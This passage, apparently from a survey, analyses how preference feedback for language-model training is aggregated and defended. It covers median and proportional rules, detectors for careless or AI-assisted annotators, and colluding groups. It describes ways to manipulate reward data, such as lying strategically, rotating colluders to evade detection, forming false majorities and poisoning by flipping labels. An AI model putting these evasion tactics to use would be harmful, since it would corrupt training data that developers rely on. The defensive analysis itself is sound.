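The second term also includes a coverage factor, but only for the best policy. This term reflects errors in the estimated weights, while the first reflects the difference between the median labeler and the average one.

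The first term is supposed to vanish as the number of labelers grows. The proof relies on a lemma that the median of many people's weights approaches their average if extreme weights are rare. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose two thirds of people give warmth a weight of 0.1 and one third give it −0.9. The average is −0.23, but the median stays at 0.1 however many people the designer recruits. The method then chooses the warmest policy, although the coldest would be better for the group. The welfare theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as symmetry, which fails when a minority feels strongly.

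Because of the second term, the guarantee requires a very large number of comparisons. The table shows how many each labeler must supply to bring that term down to 0.1, with ten features, a coverage factor of 1 and all constants ignored.

| Labelers | First term | Comparisons needed from each labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 100 billion |

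Recruiting more people shrinks the first term but increases the number of comparisons each person must make. We think this is mostly a weakness of the proof, which replaces the labelers' estimated weights with their true ones, one person at a time, and adds up the k possible errors. But if every number in a list changes by at most 0.01, the median changes by at most 0.01, however long the list is. By our rough calculation, this lets us replace k with √d in the second term when each labeler's comparisons cover all features evenly. With ten features, each labeler would then need about 10,000 comparisons, however many labelers there are. With 4,000 features, which is closer to what a language model uses, each would still need 1.6 billion.

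Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, and we know of no later test of their method on human labelers or a language model. The closest work is *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), which analyzes a simpler median. Workers report how likely one answer is to be preferred to another, and the platform uses the middle report. Even if all workers are honest, the platform's average loss never disappears, because a platform that uses the median doesn't learn to rely on the most accurate worker. This is a drawback when the question has a correct answer, but it matters less when workers are reporting their own values, since no worker is then more accurate than the others.

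### Giving each group its share

Taking the median gives everyone the same compromise. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead let the policy vary its answers so that each group's favourite appears roughly in proportion to the group's size, where a group is everyone with the same favourite answer. They call this population-proportional alignment.

Ordinary RLHF is far from proportional. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers and 49.9% prefer the other, unrestrained policy training produces the first every time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat in head-to-head votes, does the same. Under either method, a tiny change in the votes can reverse the outcome.

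Random dictatorship would give each group exactly its share, but a designer can't always work out the shares from pooled comparisons. Suppose A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. These results are possible if a third of people favour each answer, but also if two thirds favour A, the rest favour C and nobody favours B.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A in every comparison, so their group can't be larger than u, A's lowest vote share in any comparison. The rule gives each answer a probability equal to its u divided by the sum of all the u's.

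One of their examples, originally about Borda scoring, also shows how this rule responds to lying. In it, 30% of voters rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C and 25% rank them C, A, B. The lowest shares that A, B and C get in any head-to-head vote are 55%, 45% and 25%, which add up to 125%. Dividing each share by this total gives the probabilities in the fifth column. B's supporters then lie by ranking A last.

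| Favourite | Group's share | Borda score, honest | Borda score, after the lie | Proportional rule, honest | Proportional rule, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.30 (wins) | 0.85 | 44% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 1.20 | 1.20 (wins) | 36% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 20% | 25% |

Under the Borda rule, which RLHF follows in this setting, the lie raises the probability of B from zero to one. Under the proportional rule, the lie raises it from 36% to 45%, which is the group's share.

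### Why a group's size limits its influence

The second property Kim and colleagues define, population-bounded manipulability, limits how often a group can get its favourite answer by lying. Let w be the group's true share. The argument has three steps:

1. The group gains nothing by lying about its favourite, because voting for it in every comparison keeps the favourite's u as high as possible.
2. The group can lower the u of other answers by ranking them last. But an answer's own supporters still vote for it every time, so its u can't fall below their share. Together, the other u's add up to at least 1 − w.
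3. The favourite's probability is therefore at most u/(u + 1 − w), which is never more than (1 + w)/2.

In the example, the tighter limit for B's group is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55), or 45%, so the group could not have done better with a different lie. The same bound holds when all groups lie strategically at once.

Under the general limit of (1 + w)/2, a group with 1% of the population could get its favourite answer about half the time, but only if that answer also does well among other people. If nobody outside the group likes it, u and the limit are both 1%. If u is at most half and the group is not a majority, the favourite can't become the policy's majority answer.

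This limits a group's final influence but doesn't make the rule strategyproof, since B's supporters gained by lying. The argument also assumes that people care only about how often they get their first choice, so it doesn't cover someone who would misstate her favourite to help her second choice.

Proportional alignment guarantees each answer only its group's share divided by the sum of the u's, which is 80% of the share in the example. With M possible answers, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the share. If 20 answers tie in every comparison, the only fair policy uses each 5% of the time, even though half the population might have the same favourite and the other half might rank it last.

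A designer with separate records for each person can avoid this problem by using random dictatorship directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when rewards are linear, a single model can reproduce the average effect of random dictatorship.

### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three sets of simulated preferences, which concerned colours, the expertise level of answers and the style of answers. The win rate is how often people preferred the policy's choice to a baseline, which was a random film in the first test and the original language model in the second. The alignment level is the lowest ratio, across groups, of the probability of a group's favourite to that group's share, so 1 would be perfect proportionality.

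| Test | Method | Win rate | Alignment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.77 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional | 0.84 | 0.50 |

On films and colours, proportionality lowered the win rate considerably. In the other two tests, it lowered the win rate only slightly and brought little benefit. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to noise from using GPT-4.1 to decide which group each answer suited. They also offer an adjustable version of the rule that favours answers with high u. At the strongest setting, its win rate on films matched RLHF's, but its alignment level fell to zero.

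In the film test, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and 0.09 under a mild setting of the adjustable rule. This is good evidence that the rule resists lying when there are a few fixed options. The language model tests included no liars, so they can't show whether this resistance holds under fine-tuning.

### What each rule does to a minority

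Suppose 70% of people want formal answers and 30% want casual ones. A median makes every answer formal. The proportional rule makes 30% of answers casual, but it doesn't match answers to users, so users get the style they want only 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% under the median.

The median is less harsh when groups overlap, because it is taken separately for each feature. Someone outvoted on tone may still be in the majority on length. A group outnumbered on every feature has no influence, however strongly its members feel. The proportional rule also ignores strength of feeling, but it lets such a group's preferences determine some of the answers.

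The proportional rule gives malicious groups the same protection. If 2% of people ask for a harmful answer and everyone else prefers a safe one, the proportional rule produces the harmful answer 2% of the time, while a median never does. An attacker also has more reason to create a small number of fake accounts under the proportional rule, because with two possible answers, each extra 1% of the voters she controls can gain her up to 1% of the answers. Fake accounts gain her nothing under the median until they give her side a majority, which then decides every answer.

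We would use the proportional rule for matters of taste, where an occasional unwanted answer does little harm, and a median or majority rule where even a small share of bad answers is unacceptable. The designer would have to decide which questions count as matters of taste, because if the same voters decided, a strategic group could try to move its favourite issue to whichever rule suits it better.

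## Detecting individuals whose feedback is unreliable

An aggregation rule limits how far any person, honest or not, can move the result. A developer who records which labels each person gave can also look for unreliable people and discount their feedback. Detection methods compare a person's answers with known answers, her own earlier answers, other people's answers, or the choices an attentive user would tend to make.

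### Gold questions

A gold question is a feedback task with a known right answer, mixed in with the ordinary tasks. The developer counts how many each person gets right and rejects anyone below a threshold. This method is harder to use for preferences than for, say, labeling photographs of animals, because most comparisons have no right answer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two criteria for the gold questions used to check annotators. People should hardly disagree about the answer, since otherwise a developer can't tell a careless choice from an unusual taste. The questions should also look like ordinary tasks, or annotators will make an effort only on the gold questions. To find suitable questions, they use a trained reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and select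 the comparisons with probabilities closest to 0 or 1. On most of six preference datasets, when they took the 10% of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities, the answer the model scored higher matched the recorded label over 90% of the time.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions. Half of the participants saw these as ordinary comparisons, and the other half saw them with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, which is a common attention check in surveys. All 90 participants knew that a bonus depended on passing an attention check. The table shows how people did on the other seven pairs.

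| Gold questions | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed one or both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at picking out good annotators. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The observed difference between the two gaps is 4 points, and we estimate that its standard error is at least 5 points, given 45 people per version and seven scored answers per person.

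We find it more informative that the people who failed the ordinary-looking questions were 81% accurate, since someone who guessed throughout would score about 50%. If each of them either guessed throughout or was as accurate as the people who passed, only about a quarter were guessing.

### Why most rejected people can be careful

A test can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it rejects. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 guess, and that guessers pass a gold question 50% of the time while careful people pass it 95% of the time.

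| Rule for rejection | Careful people rejected, out of 900 | Guessers rejected, out of 100 | Careful share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any miss in five questions | 204 | 97 | 68% |
| Two or more misses in five | 20 | 81 | 20% |
| Two or more misses in three | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Five or more misses in twenty | 2 | 99 | 2% |

A careful person who answers each question correctly 95% of the time gets all five right only 77% of the time. Because careful people outnumber guessers nine to one, requiring a perfect score rejects more careful people than guessers. Allowing one miss cuts the number of careful people rejected by a factor of ten, but the developer catches 16 fewer guessers.

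*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge posts about well-being, used a rule like the third one. Each bundle of 30 posts contained three attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. With our pass rates, this rule would keep nearly all the careful people, but also half of the guessers. Asking more questions is the only way to improve both figures, and Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred.

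The errors may also affect some careful people more than others. Some may pass each question only 90% of the time, perhaps because they are working in a second language. A rule that requires all five answers to be right would then reject 41% of them, compared with 23% of other careful people.

### Repeated questions

A developer can check an annotator's reliability without knowing the right answers by showing her some comparisons twice and counting how often her two answers match. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this self-consistency check with the more common practice of having an expert relabel a sample of each annotator's work.

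In their model, an annotator treats a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Even when she is careful, she contradicts herself with probability δ/2. Then

P(her two answers match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose opinion on every comparison is split 70 to 30, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to hold either view. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. If δ is 0.1, she gives the same answer to a repeated question 95% of the time. To distinguish her from someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons, with a 5% chance of error either way, the developer would need about 110 repeated questions or about 10,000 expert checks, by our calculation.

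An expert who knew exactly how opinion was split on each comparison could do much better than this. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three real preference datasets, even this expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to judge the annotator reliably, but far fewer on a fourth, where most comparisons were clear-cut. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check would mean redoing a large part of her work.

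A weakness of the self-consistency check is that the developer has to know δ. The formula gives the same 86% match rate for someone who guesses on a fifth of the questions when δ is 0.1 and for a fully careful person when δ is 0.28, as it might be if the answers are hard to tell apart. A person can also be consistent without reading anything, for instance by always picking the longer answer. The study used existing datasets and did not try the check on new annotators.

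### Agreement with other people

When several people label the same items, a developer can estimate everyone's reliability without any known answers. The standard method goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority label on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
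2. Estimate each person's accuracy by comparing her labels with those guesses.
3. Work out the right answers again, giving more weight to more accurate people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

When two options are equally likely beforehand, an annotator who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). This is 2.94 for someone who is right 95% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one annotator of the first kind outweighs seven of the second. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because her answer is evidence for the other option.

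Negative weights make sense if there is a right answer and can be disastrous if there isn't. Suppose 70% of annotators like blunt answers and 30% like tactful ones, and each camp is consistent across a set of comparisons. The algorithm takes the blunt answers as right and estimates that the minority's accuracy is close to zero. It then counts each minority vote as evidence for the answer that person rejected. The minority would have had more influence under a simple vote. Dawid and Skene's method is therefore suited to factual labels, such as whether code runs, and not to labels that record what people value. (It also fails when most of the people labelling an item are lying together, since it then learns to trust the liars.)

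### A stronger and a weaker model

Neither gold questions nor repeated questions work well for ordinary users of a chat assistant, who write their own prompts and won't answer the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a test for users who occasionally see two answers and choose between them. The system takes one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and the developer counts how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If attentive people pick it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η (between 0 and 1) picks it with probability

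1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

An algorithm related to the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates how attentiveness is distributed among users, then how attentive each one is likely to be. In a simple case, 80% of users are fully attentive and pick the stronger model with probability μ = 0.74, and the rest guess. Someone who picks the stronger model in 35 of 50 comparisons is more than 99% likely to be attentive. At 30 out of 50, the probability falls to 52%.

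Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original for three pairs of answering models.

| μ for the pair | All users | Users who seemed attentive | Users who really were attentive |
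|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The test cannot identify careless users when the two models are equally good. A large gap in quality makes these users easy to find, but it also means giving many users a poor answer.

The main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. An attentive user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time because the two models are close looks the same as a careless user who guesses on most comparisons between very unequal models. The test will also class someone as careless if they ask only easy questions that both models answer well, or if they prefer the weaker model's shorter answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which helps more with differences in subject than in taste. All the users were simulated with the same tastes, so we don't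 know how often the test would misjudge real people.

### Suspect examples

A developer can also look for suspect labels first and then check who supplied them. SAFER, the method Shi and colleagues used to choose which labels to flip in the poisoning experiment described earlier, can also be used to find suspect labels.

SAFER starts from a reward model trained on safety comparisons. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. Shi and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed greatly between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how closely each was related to safety, and kept 32. A pair's score is the balance of safe over unsafe features in the preferred answer minus that balance in the rejected one. A low score suggests that the annotator may have preferred the less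 safe answer.

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring of about 102,000 pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. Removing 4% raised a 1-billion-parameter model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing more gave smaller gains. These improvements are modest, since random removal alone moved the smaller model's score by up to about a point, and the paper gives two figures half a point apart for the same 8% removal. The researchers also did not check how many of the removed labels were mistaken.

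A developer could look for unreliable individuals by comparing each person's share of the flagged pairs with her share of all pairs. If SAFER flags 4% of the data, someone with 200 labels should have about 8 flagged. Thirty would justify checking her labels, but she may have received harder comparisons, or believe that the assistant refuses too many harmless requests. As with trimming, true labels will also look suspicious on any subject where most labels are false.

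### Annotators who hand the work to an AI model

Annotators can now avoid the work by asking a chatbot for answers instead of guessing. The best recent figures are for written answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded what they copied, pasted and typed. They suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using AI. In five-minute surveys that were otherwise identical, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

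Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of them had noticed answers written by AI, and nearly two thirds of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin found no evidence that suspected AI users were faster. The suspected users' median time was 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

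We know of no comparable 2026 figure for preference labels, where the annotator clicks on an answer and leaves no text to examine. Gold questions are a poor defence against AI use because a chatbot will usually get them right, particularly if a reward model chose them for being obvious. They may still catch people who use AI only for the writing. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67% of the time, compared with 91% for other participants, perhaps because they rushed through it themselves instead of using AI.

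*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for tasks with fixed options. The developer has an AI model label the questions, then groups them by label. Within a group, an annotator's score is how often she agrees with a colleague on the same question, minus how often her answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question.

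Suppose the AI model picks A on 100 questions, A is better on 80 of them, and careful annotators are right 90% of the time. Two careful annotators agree 82% of the time on the same question and 62% of the time across different questions. Their agreement is higher on the same question because both tend to notice the model's mistakes. Each scores about 0.2, the difference between the two rates. An annotator who copies the model always answers A, so she matches a careful colleague 74% of the time in both cases and scores zero.

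Zhang and colleagues found that the test was the most robust of those they compared at detecting simulated annotators who copied an AI model or guessed on some of their tasks. It is much less secure against annotators who form their own view and then blend it with the AI's. The test also works only if the developer's model gives answers similar to those of the model the annotator used. An honest annotator who happens to agree with the model on everything also scores zero.

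### Someone who lies on one topic

All these methods look for people who are unreliable in general. Suppose instead that an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons carefully, except for the 20 that concern a company she wants to promote.

| Detector | Effect of her 20 false labels |
|---|---|
| Gold questions | None, if she answers them truthfully |
| Repeated questions | None, if she tells the same lie both times |
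| Agreement with others | Her estimated accuracy falls by about 2 points at most |
| Stronger and weaker model | Her rate of picking the stronger model changes by 2 points at most |
| SAFER | None, unless the chosen features relate to the company |

She can pass without recognising the gold questions. If the developer draws five at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them concerns her topic. The developer would need to draw 114 to have a 90% chance of including at least one that does. Choosing gold questions for their certainty makes her even harder to detect, because a contested subject is then unlikely to appear at all, and she passes as often as any other careful person.

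Checking each topic separately brings back the base-rate problem. With 1,000 people and 50 topics, the developer makes 50,000 checks. If one person is lying and each check has a 1% chance of flagging an honest person, the developer gets about 500 false alarms. Separate checks are practical only for a few topics that the developer already has reason to worry about.

### Telling dissent from misreporting

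Combining detectors can distinguish careless annotators from dissenting ones. Suppose two annotators each agree with the majority 60% of the time. When the developer repeats some questions, one gives the same answer as before 55% of the time and the other 95%. The first is probably guessing, while the second has a stable view that most people don't share.

A developer can't tell from an annotator's labels alone whether she really holds a minority view, because a strategic annotator can be just as consistent as a sincere one. Rejecting people for disagreeing would therefore remove honest dissenters along with liars. We would base rejections only on gold questions that people with very different values answer alike, and on whether each person's own answers are consistent. Disagreement with the majority would at most justify a closer look.

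The developer can also ask annotators to explain their labels. A sincere dissenter can often give a reason, such as that an answer assumes the reader has a car, and apply it to new cases. A liar can invent a reason but then has to apply it consistently, and an annotator who never read the answers will struggle to give one. We know of no test of this method on preference annotators, and they could use a chatbot to produce a plausible reason for any label. The method also favours people who write easily. It probably works best in a live conversation with a few suspects.

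### What to do with a suspect

Researchers have no settled practice for handling AI-written answers. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed such answers, 57% excluded them and 27% kept them with a label. Some acted against the workers, with 39% rejecting submissions and 39% blocking people, but 30% did nothing.

The gold-question example suggests a more graded response. These are the chances that someone is careful, given how many of five questions she missed:

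| Questions missed | Chance that she is careful |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| One | 92% |
| Two | 38% |
| Three | 3% |

A developer could reduce the weight of someone's labels according to these chances. This wastes less honest feedback than a sharp cut-off, but it still gives some guessers influence.

Further questioning works better if there is time. The developer can give ten more gold questions to the 301 people who missed at least one of the first five, and reject anyone who misses three or more of the ten. This removes 92 of the 100 guessers and only about 2 of the 900 careful people, and it takes about 3,000 extra answers instead of the 10,000 needed to retest everyone. These figures hold only if careful people's mistakes are random. Someone who fails because she disagrees with the official answers will fail the second round too, so a person should read her answers before the developer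 rejects her.

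## Detecting coordinated groups and false majorities

A detector that scores one person at a time can miss a group whose members each look ordinary. Comparing people's answers with each other may reveal the group. Suppose everyone labels the same 20 items and deviates from the usual answer on 20% of them. If two people deviate independently, they should both deviate on about 0.8 of the same items (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each deviates on exactly four items chosen at random, the chance that they deviate on the same four is 1 in 4,845.

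A developer with 1,000 annotators has 499,500 pairs to compare, so about 100 pairs would match this closely by luck. Longer records solve this problem. Two people who each deviate on 20 of 100 items should share about 4 deviations by chance. The probability that they share 18 by chance is about one in a quadrillion, so a match that close would stand out even among half a million pairs. Both people would pass a test of individual accuracy, because neither deviates more often than anyone else.

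This calculation assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose honest people get 20 hard items wrong 80% of the time and the other 80 items wrong 5% of the time. Each person still makes 20 errors, but two honest people now share about 13 of them. A developer should therefore calculate the expected overlap item by item, using how often people in general deviate on each one.

A large group can also hide by rotating its members. Suppose 50 colluders want to sway 100 items, and five false labels are enough to sway each one. If they send a random team of five to each item, every member lies ten times, but any two members lie on the same item less than once on average, so no pair looks suspicious. The developer could find this group only by noticing that 500 labels from many people all favour the same target.

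### Communities that sincerely agree

Correlated answers have a common cause, but that cause may be a shared outlook rather than a plan. For example, if the 18 shared deviations all concern recipes, both annotators may be vegan. To tell a sincere community from a coordinated group, the developer needs evidence beyond the suspicious labels.

| Evidence | Suggests coordination | Suggests a sincere community | What can mislead |
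|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Labels on an item arrive within minutes | Labels arrive over weeks | A news story can send honest people to an item together |
| Account origin | Many accounts open on one day, from a few devices | Accounts open at different times and places | A university or office may share one network |
| Target | Deviations favour one company, person or claim | Deviations follow a principle across many targets | The principle may mostly apply to one target |
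| Unrelated items | Members have nothing in common, or answer identically | Members hold related views to varying degrees | Colluders may answer honestly elsewhere |

One of these signs is rarely enough to show that a group is coordinated. Suppose that one suspicious group in 50 is coordinated, and that a sign appears in 90% of coordinated groups and 5% of sincere ones. Seeing it raises the probability of coordination from 2% to 27%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 87%. But the signs often aren't independent. A single post on a vegan forum could lead sincere members to open accounts on the same day and rate the same recipes within an hour.

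The developer could avoid judging whether each correlated cluster is genuine by giving every cluster the weight of one person. That would defeat fake accounts, but it would also reduce 300 real vegans to one vote. We would use correlation to decide which groups to investigate, and would reduce a group's weight only if other evidence also suggested coordination.

### When most of the reports are false

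Methods that score annotators by agreement, such as Dawid-Skene, give high scores to liars once liars are the majority, because these methods treat the most common answer as correct. A correlation test also fails in this case. If seven of ten annotators have agreed to give the same false answers, the three honest annotators deviate from the majority on the same items, so they look like the colluding group.

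Liars can gain this advantage without outnumbering honest people overall. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe chat messages from the labels of simulated users, half of whom were trolls. Each user supplied about ten messages. The researchers tested filters that trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels and removed examples whose labels differed from the predictions. Some filters also removed users who disagreed with the predictions too often. The table shows the error rate of the final classifier.

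| Method | Trolls reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls send only subtle unsafe messages, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users, then suspect examples | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, knowing who the trolls are | 8% | 5% |

When trolls reversed their labels, about 40% of all labels were false. The model could still learn from the honest majority to recognise the false labels, and judging each user's labels together helped because trolls lied repeatedly. Even so, 46% of what the best filter removed did not come from trolling.

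In the last column, the trolls supplied all the subtle unsafe messages, so every label on that kind of message was false. Both filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly due to the lack of correctly labelled examples. The exact figures matter less than the reversal, because the experiments used only 200 training messages at a time.

They also tested 527 messages that real users had sent to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. A user's other messages again helped identify bad ones. But the bad messages in this test were rude or irrelevant, and people who write those may not be the ones who give false feedback.

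### Objective decoupling

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens to a system that keeps learning from feedback when most evaluators are biased. Objective decoupling is their name for the result, in which the goal the system learns permanently separates from the true one. Their proof concerns a system that repeatedly chooses between actions:

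1. Suppose action A is truly better than action B by Δ, but B gets higher feedback on average.
2. A learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Judged by the feedback it receives, a good learner's regret over T steps grows no faster than √(T ln T).
3. The learner can therefore choose anything other than B only about √(T ln T) times.
4. Each time it chooses B, it loses Δ in true reward. Its true regret is at least TΔ minus a term of order √(T ln T).

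Over 5,000 steps, √(T ln T) is about 206. If we ignore constants, the learner makes the wrong choice about 96% of the time, and more feedback of the same kind increases that share.

The proof is sound but modest, because it assumes that the feedback favours the wrong action. It also doesn't depend on a majority, because a few evaluators with extreme reports can shift an average. The proof covers only learners that follow average feedback. Ghasemi and Crowley say they have also proved that Dawid-Skene fails, but their evidence about it comes from an experiment.

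Their remedy, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), gives each evaluator a weight and occasionally compares her report with a trusted signal they call an axiom, such as a safety rule or a known fact. After each check, ESA multiplies her weight by exp(−η × error), where η sets how quickly trust changes, and rescales the weights to total 1. The agent then learns from the weighted average of the reports.

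Suppose honest evaluators are off by 0.5 at each check and liars by 1.5. With η at 0.5, each check multiplies the ratio of the liars' weight to the honest evaluators' weight by 0.61. If the liars start with four times the honest evaluators' weight, they have a hundredth of it after 12 checks. An agent that checks one step in ten needs about 120 steps to make those 12 checks.

Ghasemi and Crowley ran three kinds of simulation, usually with 80% of evaluators biased:

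- In a small grid world, the biased evaluators praised a worthless "candy" square and understated the danger of lava. Agents that used the mean or the median went for the candy, while ESA learned the safe route to the goal.
- The biased evaluators of a simulated one-legged robot penalised movement. A standard agent learned to stand still. ESA learned to hop about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.
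- In a repeated choice among ten options, Dawid-Skene did well with 20% of evaluators biased and failed at 60%. ESA worked at both levels. When everyone was biased, no method worked.

These results depend on liars failing the checks. In the grid world, the trusted signal covered only lava, and ESA caught the evaluators who lied about candy because they also lied about lava. An evaluator who lied only about candy would have kept full weight. For the hopping robot, one part of the appendix describes the check as a test of whether the robot is making progress, but the list of settings gives it as the true reward. If the list is right, the agent received the true reward on a tenth of its steps.

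A further theorem shows that liars who adapt must keep their bias within 2σ, where σ is the noise in the trusted signal, or lose their influence. It assumes that the signal is an unbiased estimate of the true reward, and a safety rule falls far short of that. Bias within the limit can also change decisions. If 80% of evaluators each shifted their reports by 2σ in the same direction, they would move the average by 1.6σ, enough to reverse any choice between two actions whose true values differed by less than that.

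ESA works much like gold questions that continually adjust people's weights, so it is also weak against someone who lies on one topic. The experiments involved no humans or language models.

### Using a small trusted sample

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows why dealing with a false majority requires some trusted information. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are honest. Another 40 can copy the honest group's ratings but shuffle the items, for example by giving item 7 the rating that honest raters would give item 3. The two groups are equally large and equally consistent, so nobody can tell from the ratings alone which one is honest.

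With a few trusted ratings, the problem becomes solvable. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Assign items to raters at random.
2. Look for raters with similar rankings. If a share α of raters is honest, they form one cluster of that size, and there can be at most 1/α separate clusters as large. For α = 0.2, that is five.
3. Have the developer rate a random sample of items herself, and keep the raters whose inferred favourites score best on her ratings.

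Two raters have seldom seen the same items, so the algorithm can't compare the raters directly. Instead, it estimates every rater's complete list of top items at once, under a constraint that favours a small number of distinct lists.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the developer wants the best share β of the items. With probability 99%, the method finds a set whose average quality is within ε of the best possible. If there are about as many items as raters, and constants are ignored, the work required is

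ratings from each rater = 1/(βα³ε⁴)

ratings from the developer = ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

The developer must supply about 920 ratings, regardless of the project's size, to find the better half of the items to within 0.1 when a fifth of the raters are honest. Each rater must supply 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' number can probably be reduced, while the developer's is close to the minimum. We take the result as proof that a small trusted sample can be enough in principle, but not as a guide to how many labels a real project needs.

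The same three researchers extended the idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016). Their algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and a few verified examples are then enough to identify the right one. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

List-decodable mean estimation fits a system that has a separate preference model for each person. Each person's fitted weights are one data point, and the aim is to find the average weights of the honest people. If a fraction α of people are honest and their weights have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, the method returns a list of about 1/α candidates, and the best is within a constant times σ√(ln(2/α)/α) of the true average. With a fifth of people honest, this bound is 3.4σ times the constant,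 and collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

The theory gives much weaker guarantees for pooled comparisons. Charikar and colleagues note that their general bound is nearly vacuous for linear classification with the logistic loss, which is the loss used to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model. When α is 0.2, the bound on the excess loss is about 2.2 before constants, while a model that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69.

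Using a trusted sample also requires deciding whom to trust. In Steinhardt and colleagues' model, a rater is reliable if they rank items much as the developer does and make independent errors. That definition makes sense for grading homework, but if the ratings express values, the method would keep the people who share the developer's tastes and discard sincere raters from every other community.

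We would instead draw the trusted sample at random from people whose identity and sincerity the developer has checked, perhaps through interviews, and keep every cluster that contains anyone from the sample. A community with 5% of the population has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 59. This wouldn't exclude a liar who passed the checks, but a cluster of fake accounts would no longer be kept just because it was large.

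### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, as in reward model training, so attacks on the ranking show what a coordinated group might do to open preference data.

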